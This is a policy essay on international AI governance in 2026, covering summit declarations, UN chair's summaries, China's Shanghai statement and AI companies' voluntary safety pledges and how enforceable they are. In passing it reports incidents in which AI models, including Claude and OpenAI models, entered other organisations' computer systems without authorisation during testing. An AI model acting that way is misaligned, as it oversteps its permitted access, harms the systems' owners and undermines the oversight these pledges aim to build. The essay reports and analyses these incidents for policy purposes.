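The other common defence of consensus declarations is that they keep governments attending. Even a summit that produces only a thin text brings together ministers and officials from rival governments, who learn whom to call in an emergency. If a host insists on strong wording, some of them may stay away next time. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis called the New Delhi Declaration a necessary diplomatic step that gave many countries a common baseline. He added that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either, and had concentrated on practical results such as Britain's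 AI Safety Institute. He also valued the attention that India drew to health, farming and education, which seem to matter to far more people than the dangers of frontier models do.

Komaitis nonetheless criticized the text, saying it contained no specific commitments on safety standards or shared research and no mechanism for dealing with known harms such as biased systems and misuse of AI for surveillance. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but none of it reached the official outcome.

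The argument that attendance makes a reluctant government more willing to accept stronger texts is hard to test, since nobody knows what a government would have done if it had stayed away. The record since New Delhi has given it little support so far. The United States returned to the series and endorsed the declaration, but over the next nine months it signed neither the leaders' call in September nor the Paris Call in November.

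### Leaving the reluctant out

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a coalition statement, on 21 September 2026. It came together quickly. On 16 September, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre was in close contact with foreign colleagues about AI. He remarked that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Støre recruited at least one signatory by text message. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026).

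They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

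On paper this is far stronger than the New Delhi Declaration, because it covers verification and capability thresholds, which a government opposed to global governance would strike out. The drafters were still cautious and asked states only to explore creating an institution. They also addressed the request for "mandatory" testing to companies, although only a legislature or regulator could make a test mandatory for every company. The leaders did not promise to propose any laws.

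*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Most signatories were European, but leaders or foreign ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed. Sixteen of the 20 countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration seven months earlier. Like B, C, D and E in the last row of the toy example, they accepted the weak text with everyone else and then a stronger one among themselves.

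The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Their reasons probably differed. The Trump administration saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). France and Britain had their own projects. France was pressing the UN Security Council to take up AI and would host the Paris Call in November. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement while Britain chaired the G20.

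Despite its absence, Britain still worked with those behind the Call. On 12 November British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreeing to explore sharing knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce each other. They added that the statement created no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

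The absence of the United States and China matters a great deal if influence depends on where AI computing infrastructure is located. Together they control roughly 90% of it, by Nolan's figure, so the Call's signatories can control at most about a tenth. Under the toy example's scoring, a text that covers a tenth of the infrastructure must be ten times as strong as one that covers all of it to get the same score. That probably understates the signatories' influence, because companies must also obey the laws of the countries where they sell. The European Commission already enforces the AI Act against American developers, whatever their own government thinks of it, though that power comes from the Act and the Call doesn't add to it.

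Norwegian academics made a similar criticism in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026). Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said the Call had no real power and that Støre's signature would not control what an American company develops. He allowed that such appeals might be useful in the long run. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said the Call was a promise to want to make rules, not the rules themselves. Støre conceded that international control could not succeed without the United States and China. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who is much more sympathetic to the leaders' aims, welcomed their appeals at the UN but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (*Statement*, Aguirre, 2026).

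A coalition text can still be a basis for negotiation. Støre and Stubb now have a written position on verification that 20 governments support, and a later conference could start from it if someone calls one.

### Outvoting the reluctant

In the UN General Assembly, governments can also outvote a member that objects, though they usually prefer not to. For most resolutions, the president asks whether the Assembly wishes to adopt the draft, and it passes without a vote when nobody objects. A government that dislikes a paragraph can let the resolution pass and then distance itself from that paragraph in a speech. But any member may ask for a vote, and on most subjects a simple majority is then enough. The possibility of a vote weakens the least willing government even when no vote takes place, because holding out risks a public defeat, whereas at a summit that government can simply stay off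 the list of supporters.

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025, after months of negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The resolution created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations, but the UN Charter gives the Assembly authority over the UN's own affairs, including the power to set up subsidiary bodies, appoint people to them and approve the budget. It can therefore establish a panel by "deciding" to do so, and no parliament has to ratify the decision. On domestic policy, it can only "encourage" states or "call upon" them to act.

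Resolution 79/325 stays within these limits. The panel summarises scientific evidence without prescribing policy, and a state can ignore its findings without breaking any rule. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

In February 2026 the United States did object this time, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, but the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The New Delhi declaration later that month required consensus, so a majority could not overrule the United States. The declaration mentions neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue, an omission that Komaitis, in the DFRLab commentary, found particularly striking. American resistance could explain the omission, but the draft of 10 February did not mention them either, and India may never have proposed including them.

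Governments can vote at the UN, but this has not made them eager to negotiate about AI there. The first session of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva that July, ended with a summary rather than a negotiated declaration.

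## Chair's summaries

On the first day of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, an AFP reporter asked whether the meeting would end with a joint statement. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and co-chair of the meeting, replied that she and the other co-chair would write a summary, according to the transcript in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The delegations therefore did not have to agree on the wording.

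### What a chair can do that negotiators cannot

A chair can publish a summary without anyone's consent. Delegations may lobby the chair beforehand and complain afterwards, but none can hold up the text by rejecting a phrase.

A chair's summary can record disagreement, which the drafters of a consensus declaration have to remove. The chair can write that some participants wanted binding rules and others did not. The chair can also announce "emerging convergence", meaning that views seem to be moving closer although no government has accepted a common position. A government that would never sign a promise to report AI incidents may not mind a chair writing that interest in incident reporting is growing.

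However, a chair's summary doesn't commit any participant to its contents. A minister who attended the meeting can truthfully deny having agreed to any of it, and negotiators at the next meeting can't treat its phrases as agreed language. Its wording is also imprecise, since "many participants" could mean six governments or sixty.

Chairs have reason to be careful, because they need delegations to cooperate and a government that feels misrepresented can say so in public. In Geneva, the co-chairs had to deliberate carefully to keep every member state on board, even over how to group the topics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

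Some hosts plan a summary from the start, usually because there are too many participants, or they are too divided, to make negotiating worthwhile. Others fall back on one when a negotiation fails. Chairs also use summaries to carry ideas into a text that governments will negotiate later.

### The fallback: the G20 in 2023

India chaired the G20, a group of large economies, in 2023. The group's finance ministers met in Bengaluru that February, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They would normally have issued a joint communiqué, but Russia and China would no longer accept two paragraphs in the draft about the war. The G20's leaders had accepted the same paragraphs in Bali three months earlier, including a sentence saying that most members strongly condemned the war.

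India published the text anyway, under the title "G20 Chair's Summary and Outcome Document". It kept the two paragraphs on the war in Ukraine and noted in a footnote that all members except Russia and China had agreed to them. The double title covered both those paragraphs and the rest of the document, on subjects such as debt and food security, which every member had agreed to. India did not want to lose that work over the war. The foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi the following week ended the same way. Chairs of nuclear non-proliferation reviews have also issued their own papers after negotiations failed.

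The footnote was more informative than a consensus text could have been, because it named the two objectors and specified what they objected to. In September the G20's leaders reached consensus again by removing the passage that divided them. Their declaration recalled the discussion in Bali but did not repeat that most members had condemned the war, and it no longer recorded members' differing positions.

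### Bletchley: papers beside a declaration

The governments at Bletchley endorsed the declaration on the first day, so Britain did not need a chair's summary as a fallback. It instead used chair's papers for matters that would have been hard to negotiate in so large a group, which included China. For example, the chairs of the first day's round tables recorded the view, more pointed than anything in the declaration, that AI companies' own safety policies were only a baseline and did not replace government standards and regulation.

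The most ambitious of these papers was a separate chair's statement on safety testing. It came from a smaller session on the second day, which ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies attended, but China did not. According to the British chair, participants recognised that governments had a role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models before and after release, so that companies would not be the only ones checking their own products. Governments also planned to build their own capacity for testing.

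The British government's press release announced that countries and companies had agreed a plan. They may have agreed in the sense that nobody in the room objected, but the document was the chair's account of a session, and no company had signed it. A company that later refused to hand over a model could have said that it had never promised in writing to do so. In practice, companies gave governments uneven access.

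The paper may have been more useful as groundwork for the Seoul Declaration. The same governments that attended the testing session adopted the declaration six months later, this time endorsing wording of their own.

### The UN co-chairs' summary

A chair's summary was planned for the Geneva meeting from the start. López told reporters that, under resolution 79/325, the summary and the scientific panel's report would serve as a basis for "common understandings" that governments are to reach in 2027. The summary therefore had to prepare for negotiations at the next meeting as well as describe the discussions in Geneva.

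López and her co-chair, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, had a great deal of material. They held consultations online, in person and in writing for months before the meeting. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more submissions than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly had prescribed seven topics, which the co-chairs compressed into four clusters:

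- the opportunities and wider implications of AI
- gaps in access and capacity between countries
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

Each cluster had its own session in Geneva. The UN described the discussions as a way to find practical ideas and possible priorities for the co-chairs to consider. Closing the meeting on 7 July, Tammsaar promised to reflect faithfully "both the convergence and the diversity of views expressed", according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

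The summary appeared nine weeks later, on 8 September, and ran to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, headlined its notice *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The delay let others describe the outcome first. The day after the meeting closed, Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue had called for such a system. The Dialogue had adopted no text and so had made no collective call. The closest thing to one in Xinhua's article is a remark by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres.

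López and Tammsaar wrote that they had "observed four areas of emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies, reproduces:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries gain capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
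3. Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

The verb "observed" presents the convergence as a finding by two ambassadors, not a decision by 163 delegations. The sentences that follow do not attribute their claims to anyone, so a reader cannot tell which governments consider investment "essential", how many do or whether any disagreed. Elsewhere in the summary, the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which cover most of what governments would have to settle in a negotiation.

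The third area, on human rights, is the easiest to check because the UN has published the delegations' statements. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, examines a number of these statements. It finds no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in those of Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The paper concludes that governments are divided over the need for a rights-based approach. That may be too strong, since a government that leaves human rights out of a short speech has not rejected them. But the omissions suggest that the co-chairs found convergence partly on points that some delegations had asked for and others had not mentioned.

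The fourth area looks most like the organisers' own view. The General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, had told reporters on the first day that no country, government or company could manage AI alone, and Tammsaar used nearly the same words in his closing speech. Many delegations probably agreed. But the Assembly's president had appointed the two ambassadors who reported convergence on the value of the UN. The United States also took part in the meeting only at the working level and, as Tanner and colleagues note, talked mostly about adoption and economic growth.

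The list does not include safety as a separate subject, although safety had its own cluster and most of the groups consulted, other than governments, had ranked it first. The co-chairs may have found too little agreement on it to report.

Civil-society groups had tried to influence the summary while the co-chairs were writing it. On 31 July five coalitions published an account of the Geneva meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a voice, that speakers had dealt with human rights unevenly across clusters, and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. They wanted the summary to set a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing and deploying AI, acknowledge explicitly that international human rights law already applies to AI, and call for cooperation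 on who is liable when AI causes harm. Their most specific request was for "red lines", meaning bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and systems that make chemical, biological or nuclear threats significantly worse.

None of these requests is among the four areas of convergence. The difference is clearest on human rights, which the coalitions described as existing law and the co-chairs as something to consider. If governments had not converged on red lines, a fair summary could hardly have said that they had. But the co-chairs were free to record that some participants wanted red lines, which would have been difficult in a consensus text.

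### The Shanghai statement

China issued a chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the first day of the four-day event and ten days after the Geneva meeting closed. President Xi Jinping opened the conference that morning (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). By 14:16 Shanghai time, the news service MLex had summarised the statement (MLex, *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation*, 2026).

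So the statement cannot be a summary of what participants said over those four days, though it reads like one. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reproduces the text, in which "the Conference" noted, recognised, stressed and called for various things, all in the past tense. In the fifteen numbered points that follow, the subject changes to "we", who advocate innovation led by companies and "should" promote an "AI+" model across the economy. The statement never makes clear whether "we" means China, the conference or humanity. No point records a disagreement or attributes a view to a particular country.

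The Geneva and Shanghai texts overlap a good deal. Both chairs want to narrow the gaps between rich and poor countries and favour a large role for the UN. On other subjects, the choice of chair seems to have mattered considerably.

| Subject | UN co-chairs' areas of convergence | Chinese chair's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Everyone must consider them throughout the AI life cycle | No mention of human rights; refers to workers' rights and to equal rights for all countries |
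| Children | Singled out for protection | No mention |
| Gaps between countries | Investment, skills, cooperation and access to technology | Similar, plus new trade rules and a fair place in supply chains |
| Safety of advanced systems | No separate area; only a general reference to weighing risks | Human control of AI, guardrails for frontier models and limits on what AI agents may decide |
| International bodies | The UN as a meeting place | The UN at the centre, plus a new organisation in Shanghai |

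The comparison is a little unfair to the UN co-chairs because it compares only the four headline findings of their 18-page document with the whole of a shorter one. The two meetings also had different guests and agendas. But those differences can't easily explain the contrast on human rights. Human rights had their own cluster in Geneva because the Assembly had put them on the agenda, while China wrote its own agenda and left them out. The supply-chain point also suits China, which has spent years objecting to American restrictions on chip exports, and "AI+" is the name of a Chinese domestic policy.

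The last paragraph of the statement promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization as open to all countries and as the first intergovernmental organisation on AI. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), but only 29 countries signed the agreement to create the new body.

### Laundering an agenda or keeping a record

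Critics of chair's summaries say that hosts write down what they want, attribute it to the meeting, and later cite the meeting as support. The Shanghai statement fits this description quite well. One account of the conference, republished by the trading platform Webull, claimed that China had summarised the views of all participants after extensive consultation and that the statement "fully forges international consensus". In August, *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026) described the statement's fifteen points as a new framework for global AI governance. China may well have consulted other governments before the conference, but the statement doesn't show which of them agreed with what.

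Co-chairs of a meeting at a UN agency also failed to separate their own views from participants' commitments. In July 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) held a meeting on AI governance in Geneva, with co-chairs from the United Arab Emirates and France. Their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) sets out ten points, mostly as unattributed sentences about what governance "should" do. It ends by describing the text as the co-chairs' "vision" and, in the next sentence, as the "commitment" of diverse stakeholders. The co-chairs could present their own vision without anyone's permission, but they could not commit thousands of participants to anything. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the ITU (2025) then retitled the text "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" and suggested it as an input to the UN's Global Dialogue.

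Defenders reply that a chair's summary can record what a consensus text would leave out, and they have good examples, the best of which is India's 2023 footnote. By contrast, the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 left out the corridor conversations about loss of control. A frank chair's summary could have recorded them without asking any government to endorse them.

Even the Shanghai statement partly supports this defence. China wrote it alone, five months after endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, and used it to ask leading developers to proceed with prudence, warn of threats to power grids and financial systems, and call for clear limits on AI agents' authority. The statement is useful evidence of what China is prepared to say in public, even if it is a poor guide to the views of a hundred delegations.

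The charge of laundering is therefore strongest against a text that records no disagreement and names nobody, and weakest against one that identifies the objectors. The UN summary falls between the two. The convergence it reports is the co-chairs' own judgment, which is sometimes generous. But they admitted that large differences remain, and anyone can compare their account with the delegations' published statements.

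Governments will soon have to decide how much of the co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue they accept. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, which the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists for 3 and 4 May 2027. They must hold consultations among governments to agree on common understandings, which will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. During the consultations, any delegation that disliked a sentence in the first summary can try to keep it out of the common understandings.

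## Pledges by AI companies

Governments can declare that frontier models should be tested before release, but a handful of companies own the models and decide who may test them. A summit host that wants to announce anything more definite than shared concern therefore needs commitments from those companies. Getting a pledge takes weeks, while a law can take years, and the host can also ask foreign firms that it has no power to regulate.

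### What each side gains

A company's promise carries more weight when made beside heads of government than when published on its own website. The company also gets a say in the wording. After the White House meeting of September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the leaders there had drafted a list of principles, according to Scribner and colleagues.

Companies also hope for lighter regulation in return, though governments seldom offer it explicitly. The American vice-president came close on the day of the accord, when he praised his administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

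Some of the companies' reasons for making pledges are easier to defend than others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that voluntary measures let firms try different ways of reaching a goal and use one approach in countries with different laws. A shared pledge can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of careful testing. A company that spends three months testing a model falls behind a rival that spends a week, so it has reason to want every company to promise the same tests. This benefit disappears if rivals sign the pledge and then test less than they promised, and voluntary measures often include no way to check. Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

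### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden's White House announced the first major set of pledges in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, which makes 16. They made eight promises:

1. to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming
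2. to share information about risks with governments and one another
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
5. to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images
6. to publish what their models can and cannot do, and what people should not use them for
7. to do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
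8. to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

At first the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have signed without ever building a model to which they applied. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. That solved this problem for companies that build models, but some of the new signatories largely did not, and they had to do little to keep a promise to protect model weights.

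The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations covering the same subjects took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the pledges. The White House had set up no system for monitoring them. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without leaving any public evidence. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories on their public disclosures up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, which may understate what the companies did in private.

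### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more international. The first 16 signatories included Zhipu AI from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada, alongside the leading American developers. The Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax and the American companies Magic and Nvidia joined later.

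The text condenses all eight promises from 2023 and presents them as "current best practices". It adds a duty to publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The companies set the next summit, in France, as their deadline. Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes, then describe how the companies will manage severe risks.

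The first outcome, covered in five of the paragraphs, is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks. A company assesses a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It describes the safeguards it will use to stay below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one anyway. It also keeps investing in its ability to do all this. The second outcome, accountability, has one paragraph, in which the company assigns staff, responsibilities and money to the work. Under the third, transparency, the company reports publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments and explains how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

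The promise to halt, in the fourth paragraph, is more demanding than anything in other major company pledges. A company's threshold might be a model that would give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that its new model would do so, the company may add filters, test again and continue if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, it has promised not to deploy the model or develop it further.

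However, companies set and judge these thresholds themselves, and home governments are supposed to contribute only "as appropriate". The opening of the text also lets a company change its approach if it announces the change and gives its reasons. A company whose model is about to cross a threshold could therefore publish a new threshold with an explanation and still plausibly argue that it had kept its word. This flexibility was hard to avoid in 2024, when nobody knew how to measure most of these risks well, but it makes a company's promise to stop much weaker.

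At New Delhi in February 2026, Indian and foreign developers announced two commitments. They promised to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, so that governments could use it to make policy on jobs and skills, and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. These commitments suited India's programme and did not require any company to hold back a model.

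### The White House accord of September 2026

AI safety returned to Washington's agenda in the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Some executives were suggesting that the industry slow down, and congressional elections were five weeks away. In a poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good.

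Mascellino calls the document from the 29 September meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has one page of text and one page of signatures, from Trump and six executives: Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Zuckerberg. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, are not among the signatories.

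Each company is to have "four layers of controls and audits". The first is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same question. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are dealt with.

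The structure resembles how large companies check their financial accounts, and the board committee is probably its most useful part. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would have found such warnings harder to ignore if a committee of independent directors had been receiving them directly.

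But the auditor only assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and a weak control can meet that test. AI auditors also don't yet have detailed public standards like those used in financial audits, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work on standards and best practices. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit or to stop at a specified level of danger. The accord does not slow anything down either, although some of the executives had been asking for that.

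Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of these things. Amodei called the accord "a start" and said that how to address the risks was still under discussion, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

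Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He seemed to expect companies to comply out of fear for their business, saying that if something went wrong, "their companies are at stake". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This may be a version of the ten-person committee he had mentioned at the signing, but a group led by an intelligence chief is an odd choice for reading auditors' reports.

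### The Paris Call of November 2026

Companies and governments signed the same text in Paris, which makes it harder to interpret than the White House accord. "We" sometimes means everybody, while some clauses apply only to "policy makers" or to "developers of frontier models". The clauses are sorted below by whom they bind and how strong the verb is.

| Who | "Commit" or "agree" | "Recognize", "acknowledge" or "affirm" |
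|---|---|---|
| All signatories | To establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository; to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; to share information and build early-warning systems | That everyone is accountable according to their role; that better reporting of serious incidents would be valuable, as would exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
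| Governments | To offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | That laws need to make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; to support independent evaluation where appropriate; to have mechanisms that can shut a model down; to work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight | That removing a model's safeguards is a risk; that internal governance must include continuous risk management, red-teaming and reporting lines that protect researchers |

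The developers made most of the specific promises. The governments made only one separate commitment, on whistleblowers. On liability, they merely recognised a need for action, although only they can change the law. A promise to make developers pay for large-scale damage would have been awkward to present to developers who were about to sign the same document.

Even the pledges with strong verbs are qualified. Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently admits very few evaluators can keep that promise without admitting more. The shutdown clause is firmer and usefully extends to training and internal use before a model's public release, but it covers only operations within the developer's control. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish the weights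 of some of their models and cannot shut down copies that other people are running. The clause also requires developers to have the means to shut a model down but does not specify when to use them.

The toughest-sounding commitment in the document, "strict compliance" with safety standards, has force only if a national authority has set or recognised such standards. In the EU, the AI Act already obliges companies to comply with its rules, so the clause adds something only where standards are voluntary. In the United States, where Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have their headquarters, the federal government preferred to let the companies regulate themselves.

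Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in both Washington and Paris. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the American text. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone ("de tous"), although neither the United States nor China had signed.

Most of the differences between the published lists of signatories are due to timing. On the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc still gave the same names as the Canadian government's list from the day before, probably from an early version, although Government.nl had published its longer list of governments that morning. Timing does not explain why the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, because that list gives 9 November as the signing date for everyone on it and mentions no withdrawal. The omission seems more likely to be a clerical error than a sign that the company changed its mind. Together, the lists name nine governments and ten companies.

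CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, said the Paris Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. CeSIA had asked for such a limit in September, when it and two other organisations urged governments in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The Paris Call mentions growing autonomy and loss of control among the risks that a future framework should cover, but it prohibits no capability. The criticism is fair on this point, and a comparison with the earlier pledges strengthens it.

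| Pledge | Outside scrutiny | Point at which a company must stop | What it must publish | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | External red-teaming | None | Reports on capabilities, limits and safety | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | External red-teaming; outside evaluations considered "as appropriate" | When safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's own thresholds | A safety framework | The next summit, February 2025 |
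| White House, 2026 | An independent auditor or evaluator | None | Nothing under the four layers | None |
| Paris, 2026 | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None, but a means of shutdown must exist | Capabilities, limits, known risks and non-sensitive evaluation findings | None |

The 2026 texts contain more about who should inspect AI companies and less about what should happen if inspectors find something alarming. One possible reason is that promises to stop at a set threshold had become harder to make. In 2024 such promises concerned models that might exist one day, but by late 2026 three of the leading developers had already seen their models break into other people's computers.

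### What can hold a company to its word

A member of the public cannot normally sue a company for breaking a pledge. A contract generally requires each side to give something in exchange, and the public gives nothing in exchange for a pledge made to everyone. The company can still face legal action if it used the pledge to sell something.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial practices. Since the late 1990s it has used this power to enforce privacy policies, including those that no law required, reasoning that customers had relied on them. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the settlement. The same reasoning could extend to a safety pledge, but the commission would have to show that the pledge was likely to affect customers' decisions. That is plausible for a promise about children's safety on a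 chatbot, but much less so for a threshold on biological weapons, because few people look it up before they subscribe.

EU law is more explicit. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it has said it follows, if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and if the breach would probably affect what an average consumer buys. The Paris Call's choice of verbs could therefore affect a developer's liability. A developer that advertised its adherence but had no way of shutting down its models would have broken a firm commitment that an inspector could check, while one that merely "recognized the importance" of internal red-teaming would face little legal risk. The directive protects only consumers, so it does not cover the businesses that provide much of the AI industry's revenue.

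American securities law also punishes companies for false statements that matter to people buying shares, but judges often find that no sensible investor would rely on general talk about ethics. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's code of conduct, because the court considered the code aspirational. Statements of fact carry more legal risk. The Brazilian mining company Vale assured investors that its dams were safe, and one of them collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. The American securities regulator accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent certificates of stability, and the company paid $55.9 million to settle. An AI company that tells shareholders that an independent auditor has found its controls effective will be making the same kind of statement. In this respect the White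 House accord could create more legal risk for its signatories than the Seoul commitments do, even though its signatories promise less.

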